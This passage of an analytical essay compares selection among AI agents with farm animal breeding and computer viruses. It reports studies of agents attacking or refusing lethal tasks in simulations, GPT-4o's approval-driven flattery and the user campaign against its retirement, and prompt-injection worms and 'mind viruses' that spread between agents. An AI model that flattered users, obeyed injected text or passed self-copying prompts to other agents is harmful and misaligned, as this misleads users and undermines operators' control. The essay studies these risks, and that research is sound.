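*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to Spiegelman's experiment. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve multiplication and subtraction problems with five-digit numbers. They differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. Agents that go bankrupt disappear, and a language model writes replacements by varying the prompts of the most profitable survivors.

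In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for wrong answers but paid one unit for every token they wrote. In a control version, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and picked parents at random. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
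|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

In the second market, an agent that writes 309 tokens per answer loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that writes 160 tokens lasts until the seventeenth. Prompts that kept answers short, such as "You are a silent calculator", therefore spread, and the agents stopped working through the problems. Accuracy collapsed because errors carried no penalty, much as Spiegelman's RNA lost its coat genes in a test tube, where it didn't need a coat.

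Accuracy also rose in the control, which had no selection. That rise might be chance, or the model might tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Accuracy in the two markets still differed clearly from the control, so selection accounts for much of the change.

Charging for tokens also reduced diversity. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Because the agents did not interact, nothing held the leading lineage back the way parasites did in Ray's experiment. The agents also could not plan ahead, because the researchers gave them no memory and never told them how the market worked or how they were doing. The experiment therefore shows how selection affects capable agents that cannot anticipate it, but not what such agents would do if they could.

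Competition among agents can favour more than one lineage. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents earn wealth by contributing to successful solutions, and wealthy agents survive longer and are more likely to seed new variants. In one run, agents that carried out tasks produced a long line of descendants. A family that wrote final answers also branched, because good final answers became valuable once the earlier steps were reliable. Planners and literature searchers branched much less. Division of labour may therefore preserve some variety without parasites, though a single run is weak evidence.

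### Attacking, sharing and reproducing

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents decide whether to reproduce. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and each food source provides 50. An agent can give energy to others, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring.

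With plenty of food, and with attacks and sharing switched off, a population of agents running on GPT-4o-mini grew exponentially for 200 steps. The researchers had not told the agents to multiply. Most reproduced as soon as they had enough energy, while some saved up more first. The researchers tested only this model because unlimited growth made the experiment too expensive, so a budget limited the population, as it does with commercial agents.

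The prompt hinted at reproduction by listing it among the few available actions, and it included how many steps each agent had survived and who its descendants were. All the agents also started with the same model and prompt, so selection had little inherited variation to act on. The experiment shows that agents may copy themselves when a prompt gives them the option, but it doesn't show that they have a drive to do so.

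In later runs, the researchers allowed attacks and sharing but capped the population at 60. GPT-4o agents shared often and sometimes attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and shared little. The models differed most when two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food available. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

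Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the model's aggression reflected a real survival instinct, but it could equally mean that the model was continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six trials per condition. If so, attacks fell from five to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

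The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, but several other models, including GPT-4o, obeyed in only a third of trials. An agent could refuse without having a survival instinct, because dying on the way would also mean failing the task.

*The Energy Society* (2026) describes agents that use up part of a budget with every token they generate and stop running when it is gone. When the researchers changed the setting from competitive to cooperative, agents began donating to reactivate others, sometimes shutting themselves down by doing so. These agents were under the same kind of resource pressure as Pilgrim's, but they knew their situation and could respond to it.

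### Telling agents that they face themselves

Theories of cooperation between copies assume that agents recognise their similarity and reason from it. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested the effect of simply telling agents that they are similar. In each of the 20 rounds of its public goods game, two players receive 10 points each and choose how many to put in a shared pot, which grows by 60 per cent before they split it equally. A player who contributes a point gets back only 0.8, but the other player also gets 0.8.

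In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the same model. The researchers ran 100 games for each combination of instructions. When both players were told to maximise their own payoff, the false claim made all four models contribute about two to three points more per round. When both were told to put collective welfare first, it made them contribute between 0.4 and 2.8 points less.

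The second study reworded the prompts, stopped reminding players whom they faced and no longer asked for their reasoning. In the same two combinations, every difference shrank to less than 0.7 points, and some changed direction. In the third study, four real copies of each model played together in 50 games per condition. Claude Sonnet 4 agents with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when they were told they faced copies, the reverse of the first study's result. GPT-4o showed no significant effect. Telling agents that they are playing themselves can therefore change their behaviour, but the effect depends on the model, the wording and the number of players.

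In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and sampled each decision ten times. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, a range that includes the two-thirds threshold calculated earlier for one set of payoffs. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but not at all at 100.

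In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff and rarely to the welfare of both players. At high scores, many reasoned that the other player would choose as they did, which is known as superrationality. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise, so an opponent that faked a high score might persuade them to cooperate and then defect against them. Agents that could read each other's programs, as in program equilibrium, would not have to rely on such a score.

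### Where the cooperation came from

Agents might cooperate because they foresee the consequences, because training has made them agreeable, or because they were instructed to. The experiments provide evidence for each explanation in different games.

Foresight seems to help when an agent will share in the future benefits. Extended reasoning raised survival in Rehm's harshest fishery, and GovSim's groups lasted longer when the prompt included the limit, already calculated. Reasoning can hurt the group when agents gain by free-riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models contributed less than conventional ones to a public good, even though players could join an institution that punished free-riders. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 earned more than GPT-4o in mixed groups, but groups with more copies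 of o1 earned less overall.

In such a mixed group, o1 gets some of its points from GPT-4o's contributions, as a parasite feeds on its host. If people ran more copies of whichever model earned more, o1 would spread. Unlike parasites, free-riders and the programs that cheated a scorer do not need anyone to exploit. Free-riders keep their own points even when no one contributes, so they could replace the contributors completely.

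Training is the most likely reason for the differences in the donor game, since all three models were told to maximise their own resources. It may also explain why Claude models shared energy where GPT-4o attacked. But training could produce dispositions other than "agreeable". A model may also have learned from textbooks that defection is the standard answer in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and that cooperation can benefit a player in a repeated game. To limit this effect, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* did not tell models that the game would repeat.

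The evidence on the effect of instructions is the most direct, because Rehm changed one sentence and kept the rest of the situation the same, as did Masumori and Ikegami. The effects were large enough that it is risky to treat any single cooperation rate as a fixed property of a model. But deployed agents also run on instructions, so these results are partly evidence about them, and their owners could get much more or much less cooperation from the same weights by changing the instructions.

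Matching human behaviour would not settle the question. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open-weight models with people in a large repeated prisoner's dilemma. One model matched the overall pattern, in which cooperation fell early and then stabilised, but not individual behaviour. Longer simulations would not settle the question either if they leave out selection. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 50 agents with fixed personas and self-written memories gradually settled into lasting pairs. Stable pairs could make reciprocity easier, but how good a partner an agent was did not affect how many copies of it there were.

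A simulated fishery with an announced final month could separate the three explanations. Fish left after that month are worthless, so a self-interested agent with foresight would conserve the stock at first, then take all it could in the final month or earlier. An agent that cooperates because training made it agreeable would still leave a fair share for the others. If instructions are responsible, behaviour should change when researchers replace a neutral prompt with a selfish or public-spirited one. Researchers could also compare versions of a model from before and after helpfulness training, once they had checked that both understand the rules. Replacing the fish with an unfamiliar story would make textbook answers less useful, and running each condition dozens of times would make chance differences easier to recognise.

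Testing whether the cooperation lasts would also require copying the agents. Agents with different models and instructions would share one world, pay for their own computing and decide whether to spend their earnings on more copies. A second set of runs would copy agents at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, to show which changes come from selection. If agents that understood the rules became as selfish as agents that did not, foresight would not have preserved cooperation.

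## Evidence from selection by owners: farm animals and AI products

Experiments that let AI agents multiply are still small and short. But farmers have for thousands of years chosen which animals breed, and companies and their customers already choose which AI models run. For both of these breeder settings, we have records of the traits owners selected for and the other traits that came with them. The animal experiments ran for more generations and under tighter control than selection among AI models, but animals vary through blind mutation and cannot anticipate a breeder's choices.

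### Hens that share a cage

An egg producer who breeds from the best individual layers can end up with fewer eggs. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, and they peck and cannibalise the others. Breeders therefore separate a hen's hereditary effect on her own laying from her effect on her cage-mates. In a cage of n hens, her total effect is

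T = D + (n − 1) · S

where D is the effect on her own output and S is the effect on each of the others. If aggression gains a hen 20 eggs but costs each of eight cage-mates 5, T is −20. A breeder who ranks individual hens will favour the aggressive one, while a breeder who ranks whole cages will reject her.

In an experiment begun in 1982, Muir ranked whole cages of White Leghorns, a laying breed (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). Muir housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and either bred from the whole family or rejected it. Yearly mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, and output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. They survived 348 days of the year instead of 169, while their daily rate of laying rose by less than a third.

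Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, which suggests that selection mainly favoured variants already in the flock. Unselected hens kept one to a cage had a mortality of 9.1 per cent, and by the sixth generation the selected hens in shared cages died at no higher a rate. But Muir's unselected line never lived in shared cages, so comparing the two lines can't show whether conditions in those cages had also improved over the years.

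An experiment with Japanese quail directly compared the two ways of ranking. Researchers selected two lines for body weight while restricting the birds' access to food, ranking one line on D alone and the other on an estimate of T. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that, over 23 rounds of selection, the line ranked on T gained about half a gram per round. The line ranked on D gained no weight, and more of its birds died. Both effects were only about twice their stated uncertainty, so the evidence for them is weaker than for Muir's large changes. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes a similar contrast in the plant *Arabidopsis*, whose leaf area responded to selection among groups but not among individuals.

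An aggressive hen gains at her neighbours' expense, as a parasite does. Tierra's hosts had to evolve resistance to their parasites, but Muir removed the advantage of aggression by changing the criterion for selecting hens, without having to measure aggression. A company that runs AI agents in teams can also choose its selection criterion. If it makes more copies of whichever agent completes the most tasks, it may favour agents that take credit or computing time from their teammates. It could copy the most productive teams instead.

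*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* explains that group selection works best when groups are small, members are closely related, few individuals move between groups, and failed groups leave no survivors. These conditions seem rare in nature, but a company could arrange all of them by copying and deleting whole teams of AI agents.

### Growth that outpaced the heart

Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, have undergone long and intense selection for fast growth. Researchers compared strains that breeders had stopped selecting in different years, which helps to separate the effect of breeding from that of better farming. At 56 days old, the 1957 strain weighed 0.90 kg and the 2005 strain 4.20 kg, according to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*. The newer birds also ate a third less feed per gram gained. Broilers now reach market weight in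 five or six weeks, compared with 10 to 12 in the 1950s. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that breast muscle has roughly doubled as a share of body weight.

The heart and lungs did not keep pace, so large muscles can need more oxygen than these organs supply. This makes the birds prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that can kill them. When researchers compared two strains, more birds died of ascites in the strain that gained more weight. Breeders wanted meat and efficient use of feed, and a bird could score well on both with a heart barely adequate for its body.

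Spiegelman's RNA evolved to be copied faster, whereas breeders selected broilers to produce meat faster. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* notes that growth and reproduction are negatively correlated in these birds. Breeders work around this by selecting male lines mainly for growth and efficiency, and female lines for reproduction as well as growth. Without an owner, a trait that reduced fertility would usually become rarer, but broilers spread because people hatch billions of them for their meat.

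### What feral animals regain and keep

Müller and colleagues expect that later selection could restore traits that an AI's developers had bred out. The nearest precedent is farm animals and crops that escaped human control. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on them in *Getting Back to Nature* and found that going feral does not simply reverse domestication.

Domestic animals that go feral often become wary and aggressive again. Feral roosters, for example, are more aggressive and more alert to predators than domestic ones. Domestication also shrank the brains of many animals, but most studies of feral mammals have found no increase in brain size since. Dingoes, whose ancestors went feral at least 3,000 years ago, are an exception, so other species may have had too little time or too little hereditary variation to regain larger brains.

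Wild rice drops its seeds, but farmers selected plants that held them until harvest. A change in a gene called *sh4* partly explains this difference. Two groups of weedy rice in the United States now drop their seeds again, though they still carry the domestic version of *sh4*. Each group regained the trait through changes elsewhere in its genome. Some weedy rice in South-East Asia regained the wild version of *sh4* by crossing with wild plants.

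Feral populations can also benefit from traits that breeders selected for. Genes from domestic pigs may have made some wild boar near farms more fertile, and Gering and colleagues suspect that genes for fast growth or high fertility often help when a feral population is spreading. An AI agent that escaped its owner would likewise keep the abilities its developers had selected for.

These findings are limited even for animals, because researchers have not systematically separated inherited changes in behaviour from learning, and many studies compare feral animals with domestic ones from a different source population. AI models also have no wild relatives to breed with, though people can retrain public models or merge them with others. The rice example suggests that even if someone inspects such a model and finds its original safety training intact, the behaviour that training suppressed could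 have returned through a different mechanism.

### Which AI models people run

A business that builds software on an AI model usually pays by the token and weighs the model's quality against its price and speed. Many people use whichever model their app selects by default. Developers decide which models stay available. These decisions affect how much computing power each model gets, which is its fitness in Harris's sense.

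Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. It charges 5.5 per cent when customers buy credits, so it benefits when developers spend more and spread their spending among rival models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) wrote *State of AI* for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The paper concludes that no single model suits every use, which favours OpenRouter because it sells access to many models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) independently collected OpenRouter's published figures for *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and checked many of their findings against Microsoft's cloud records. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or Amazon, which also sell access to models.

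The cheapest AI models did not displace more expensive ones in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that models with public weights cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. The public models' share of tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, but fell back to 25 per cent by December. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as the small public model Qwen 2 7B, but people used it about 9,000 times as much.

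The most capable models did not dominate the market either. On the index of test scores that Demirer and colleagues used, the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but about 90 per cent of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. Programmers used stronger models than translators did, and different models led in different kinds of work. Varied demand therefore preserved some diversity without any parasites. It did not keep particular models popular for long, since none of December's ten most popular models had been on the market in February.

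Use of cheap models grew greatly in 2026. By July, Chinese models with public weights held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models with public weights processed 56 per cent of August's tokens at Vercel, which also sells access to many models. In early December, the top three models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were "Flash" models, a name that developers give to fast, cheap versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 came first with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, over six times as many as Claude Opus 5.5 in fourth place.

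Token counts overstate this success, because an expensive model can earn most of the money from a small share of the tokens. For example, a model that handles a tenth of the tokens at 20 times its rivals' price earns 69 per cent of the revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that spending rose only 7.6-fold between January and November, as the average price fell by 83 per cent. Spending is probably closer than token counts to Harris's measure of fitness, because larger models need more computing power per token, but prices also include profit. The platform-wide total doesn't show how much of the money still went to the most capable models.

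OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young software companies. A business that has settled on one developer's models can buy from that developer directly, so people who compare prices are probably over-represented on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating its market shares as representative of the whole industry.

Customers value speed as well as low prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, among companies running the same public model, those that generate text faster tend to charge more. But generating text faster doesn't make a model faster to copy. Copying a file of weights is quick for any model, so a model's spread depends on how many people want to run it.

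Defaults can move users without their comparing quality or price. When DeepSeek released the version that now leads the rankings, it kept the old access point, so developers' programs could switch to the new version without code changes. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of token use, attributes much of the new version's growth to this arrangement, along with better coding skills and low prices. By 1 November the model had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens, the largest share for any single model since the ranking began. Low prices and convenience can therefore push a market towards monoculture even when hundreds of alternatives are available.

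### How approval produced flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

User approval influenced the update at two stages. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, it tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at this stage, and it gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts.

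OpenAI did not want a flattering model, and its published guidelines discouraged flattery. Flattery spread because it earned approval, and no test gave enough weight to the honesty it displaced. Training selects in the same way for any trait that accompanies reward. When OpenAI then chose between finished versions, it repeated the error instead of catching it, because it relied on the same kind of evidence.

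The company called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness, so the account does not establish how much the ratings contributed. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the problem as an honest mistake that it was already fixing, but it also made the unflattering disclosure that it had overruled its own testers.

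### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as the new default. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

Some users described the change as a bereavement. One comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reads "Its removal feels like losing a companion", and the title of *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) has a similar tone. Others complained about practical problems, such as weaker reasoning in the new version. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from the campaign. Users' reasons included the value they had built up through long use, doubts that the replacement was adequate, and objections to how OpenAI made its decisions. OpenAI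 later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

This is a mild, real example of the hard-to-remove AI that Hendrycks describes. OpenAI had reasons to retire GPT-4o. It listed a reduction in unhealthy "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, and a member of its technical staff publicly called the older model "insufficiently aligned". Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o tried to stay in service, but a model can be hard to retire without trying to stay. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional rapport can lead users to oppose its retirement.

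The users won a delay in GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI kept control throughout. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. An older version of GPT-4o remained available to software developers after the retirement.

Posts under a protest hashtag cannot show how many of ChatGPT's users cared about GPT-4o, or whether attachment mattered more than practical needs. Restoring GPT-4o was also only sorting, since it kept an existing model running for longer. Attachment would build up over model generations only if later models inherited whatever caused it, and a company that sees emotional reliance as a fault can select against it.

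### Which side effects owners correct

Owners select by their own criteria rather than for copying speed itself, so a chicken that breeds poorly or a model that costs 38 times as much as a rival can still spread if people want what it provides. Nothing stops traits outside those criteria from getting worse as the selected traits improve.

Defenders of the domestication argument can reply that owners notice such damage and repair it. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update three days after completing the release. It then promised to test for flattery and to let problems of behaviour or personality block future releases. Muir greatly reduced deaths in shared cages within a few generations. Selection for growth had made broilers fatter, and *Fighting Fat With Fat* describes how breeders partly reversed this with more refined selection.

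Excess fat wastes feed, however, so breeders had a financial reason to reduce it. Other side effects are expensive to correct. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a slower-growing bird, bred for better welfare, would need 27 per cent more feed energy to reach slaughter weight. Breeders know how to select for welfare, and *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* sets out several ways to do it. But a farmer who alone switched to slower-growing birds would have higher costs than competitors, just as an AI company would if it alone paid for a safety measure.

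Owners also have to find a side effect before they can correct it. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was visible in ordinary conversations, and about 500 million people were using it each week. Faults that are rare or appear only when nobody is checking could persist through many rounds of selection, even by a careful owner.

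## Evidence on what spreads without an owner's choice

Farmers and AI companies choose what to copy, but a computer virus spreads without the consent of the people whose machines copy it. Researchers have looked for similar spread in the messages AI agents send one another, the prompts chatbot users repost, and the text one model writes and another trains on. Software or text that spread this way would be a parasite, like those in Tierra, but it could adapt only if it also met Lewontin's conditions.

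### Computer viruses

A computer virus copies itself into other programs, and a worm spreads from machine to machine. Both are parasites because they use processors and memory that belong to someone else, but it is less clear that they evolve.

*Imitation of Life* (2011) points out that computers copy files almost perfectly, so an evolving program has to carry its own means of mutation. Even that may not be enough. According to *Taking the redpill* (2011), Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször concluded that the machine code of ordinary personal computers allows too few neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm, for new functions to develop. Without these harmless intermediate steps, a useful change that needs several mutations has to arise all at once.

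Some computer viruses change as they copy themselves. According to *Darwin inside the machines* (2011), they change their appearance to avoid detection, whereas biological viruses constantly test new ways to exploit their surroundings. A programmer wrote the routine that produces the disguises. If every copy gets a new disguise at random, it doesn't inherit the one that helped its parent survive, so selection can't improve the disguises over time. Suppose a scanner recognises half the possible disguises and deletes every virus that has one of them. All the survivors have disguises that work, but half of their copies get disguises that don't. In the Price equation, the transmission term of −0.5 cancels the selection term of 0.5, and the viruses are as easy to catch after a hundred rounds as they were at the start.

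Most of the improvement therefore comes from people, who write new viruses when defenders catch the old ones. Antivirus software selects among the versions, since the ones it misses become more common. *Darwin inside the machines* raises the possibility that viruses could one day evolve new functions without programmers. Sceptics had objected that malicious software lacks the time and numbers that biological evolution needs. The paper argues that computer viruses reproduce far faster than bacteria and would face stronger selection, so they could fit a comparable number of generations into a few weeks.

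Boudry bases his forecast of a long arms race with feral AI on the "decades-long natural experiment" of computer viruses and worms. These have been spreading since the 1980s without taking over the internet or coming close to bringing down civilisation. Defenders have usually caught up with a new virus long before it reached every computer.

The outcome so far fits Boudry's claim, though viruses could do enormous damage without bringing down civilisation. The bigger problem with this evidence is that people wrote most of the changes on both sides. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a research worm that partly removes this dependence on people. An AI agent studies each machine the worm reaches and works out an attack to suit it, so new attacks would no longer have to wait for a programmer. The agent then starts independent copies of the worm. The worm spread across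 a realistic test network using a small public model, so no AI company could have stopped it by cutting off access.

The need for computing power helps defenders. One of Boudry's readers points out that every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, and that a self-improving AI would have to steal so much computing power that it could hardly hide. Small models need less computing power, which weakens this argument for worms that merely spread, but not for worms that retrain themselves. The history of computer viruses is therefore good evidence that defenders can contain self-copying software that people write, but much weaker evidence about software that redesigns itself.

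### Text that spreads between agents

Language-model agents receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an agent may obey an instruction hidden in a message or web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the instruction is to pass the text on, the text becomes a replicator that runs on the agent's computing power.

Since 2024, researchers have demonstrated text that spreads between AI systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an early system, Morris II, with showing that self-copying prompts could spread through applications built on generative AI. Another, Prompt Infection, showed that malicious instructions could pass directly from one model to another. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a single message started an infection that survived restarts and spread to new agents that the infected one met. The researchers ran the attack on a controlled testbed with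 five language models. They also examined public configurations of the agent software, none of which enabled the controls that could have broken the infection cycle.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, also measured how such text changes as it spreads. They studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to persuade other agents to adopt them. In one of their two set-ups, agents exchanged messages in pairs. The researchers then wiped the agents' context, leaving only the files the agents had saved, and paired the infected agents with new ones.

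If an infected agent converts a fraction p of the agents it meets, the idea keeps spreading only if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others on average. Agents that had saved the idea in their standing instructions converted 55 per cent of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it elsewhere converted 17 per cent and would need six.

Susceptibility depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the ideas even when the researchers put them in its instructions, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the other set-up, with teams of six coding agents, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones such as concern for whales.

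A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to breed texts that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested more than 150 texts over 15 generations, and none spread beyond the first new agent, so selection had no resistant variants to act on. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. The researchers do not rule out that a more sophisticated attack would succeed.

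The team created the ideas by having a language model rewrite candidate texts and keeping the versions that spread best, which is a breeder setting. But agents also changed the texts as they passed them on, often rewording an idea and making it milder. One text started as the claim that AI agents owed their autonomy to American technology. After many meetings, it had become only the claim that they depended on a common type of computer system. Some of the milder versions spread just as well as the originals.

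The team followed four texts through 20 successive rounds of meetings to see whether selection would improve them. Altered versions of two texts mostly died out, while the other two accumulated changes. The researchers tested surviving variants on new agents, 50 times each, and some spread better than the originals. Parasites of AI agents can therefore adapt by selection, at least in a laboratory. The evidence is thin, because the score of a variant that truly converts half the agents exposed to it would often be off by 7 percentage points in 50 tests. Agents introduced the variation while rewriting the text, so it was unlike a copying error.

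### Attempts on a social network for agents

In early 2026, tens of thousands of agents began reading one another's posts on Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people typically configure and oversee these agents, so it is often unclear whether a post was an agent's idea or its owner's.

Attempts to manipulate agents were common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that found 506 prompt-injection attacks in the first 72 hours. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes posts that seem designed to target other agents. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. Social engineering (manipulation through persuasion or deceit) made up 31.9 per cent of attacks, and prompt injection 3.7 per cent. Hostile posts received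 six times as much engagement as normal ones.

However, an agent can engage with a post without copying it, for example by replying to warn others about it. Tenable's *undercover on moltbook*, written by someone who joined the network posing as a bot, reports no sign that attackers were compromising bots in bulk.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for actual copying in 1.4 million posts from before mid-March. They removed a large spam campaign, filtered the rest by keyword, and had a language model judge about 35,000 candidates. About 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, were attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers then looked for other posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

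One chain letter asked agents to post in a particular forum and to keep passing on the invitation. Some agents did, but most of the messages came from seven accounts that posted in step with one another. When those accounts stopped, the other agents soon stopped too. Most of the other clusters looked similar. The partial exception was an invented religion called Crustafarianism. It continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but it was also famous among people, who may have told their agents about it.

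A steady supply of posts can make text look contagious even if its fitness is below 1. If 100 posts from bots lead to 20 reposts, those lead to 4 more, and those to about 1, the text has reached 25 other agents and will disappear once the bots stop. The Moltbook chain letter behaved like this or spread even less, since the researchers found no second generation of reposts.

The team also built its own version of the network and tried to breed posts that would spread there. Some posts infected the first agent, but none infected a second through the first agent's posts. Agents distrusted posts more than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea when agents rewrote it. The researchers had some success only when they combined the text with a conventional malicious program, and they tested that combination for a single step.

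The search of real posts was rough and would have missed subtle text that contained no request to pass it on. Self-spreading text may also be less useful on Moltbook, where anyone who wants to reach many agents can post repeatedly. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect it to be more useful for reaching agents deep inside a company, which outsiders cannot contact directly.

### Personas that chatbot users repost

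Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post from September 2025, describes text that spreads with people's help. Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for users who had become devoted to a chatbot persona, a character that the model plays. Many of the personas wrote about spirals, consciousness and recursion, so Lopez calls them Spiral Personas.

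Lopez mostly documented public posting. In April 2025 many users began to report that they had "awakened" their chatbot. They then posted long texts by the chatbot's persona, and their earlier interests faded from their accounts. Some shared "seeds", prompts intended to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others shared "spores", files for recreating one particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half of them worked, even in GPT-5. The activity declined noticeably from August 2025.

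Users copy the seeds and AI companies' computers run them, so seeds are parasites in the same sense as Tierra's programs. Lopez uses the word more narrowly, for personas that harm their users, and judges that most personas are harmful because they reinforce false beliefs. One reader objected that the users may think they are helping sentient beings, which would make this misguided altruism rather than parasitism. Lopez replied that a willing host can still have a parasite. The seeds get copied whether or not the objection is right, but it matters for judging harm and for explaining why people repost them.

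Lopez infers the cause largely from timing. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, a few days before the sudden increase, and on 10 April it gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats, which some users credited for their persona. Lopez considers whether the personas deliberately pursue their own aims, but thinks it more likely that they stumbled on behaviour that happens to spread. Lopez selected accounts that fitted the pattern and had no comparison group, so the post can't show how common or harmful such personas are.

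The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o, probably in part because it was so widely used. Lopez cites an estimate that it answered 65 per cent of ChatGPT queries, so it would have been involved in about two-thirds of cases even if every ChatGPT model had been equally susceptible. "Vast majority" suggests a larger share, but Lopez gives no figure. The decline began in the month when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, which also fits a parasite that depends on one host. But paying customers soon had the model back, and other models could keep a persona going once it had started.

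*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that the replicator is the pattern of text and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads at users' expense. How much harm selection allows would depend on how the text spreads. A persona that depends on one user for months does better when that user stays well, whereas one that spreads by getting into the training data of future models only needs the user to post it once.

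The essay predicts that distinct strains will appear, each suited to a different way of spreading. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Testing this would require data on each seed's share over time, which Lopez did not collect. There may also have been too few generations for strains to separate.

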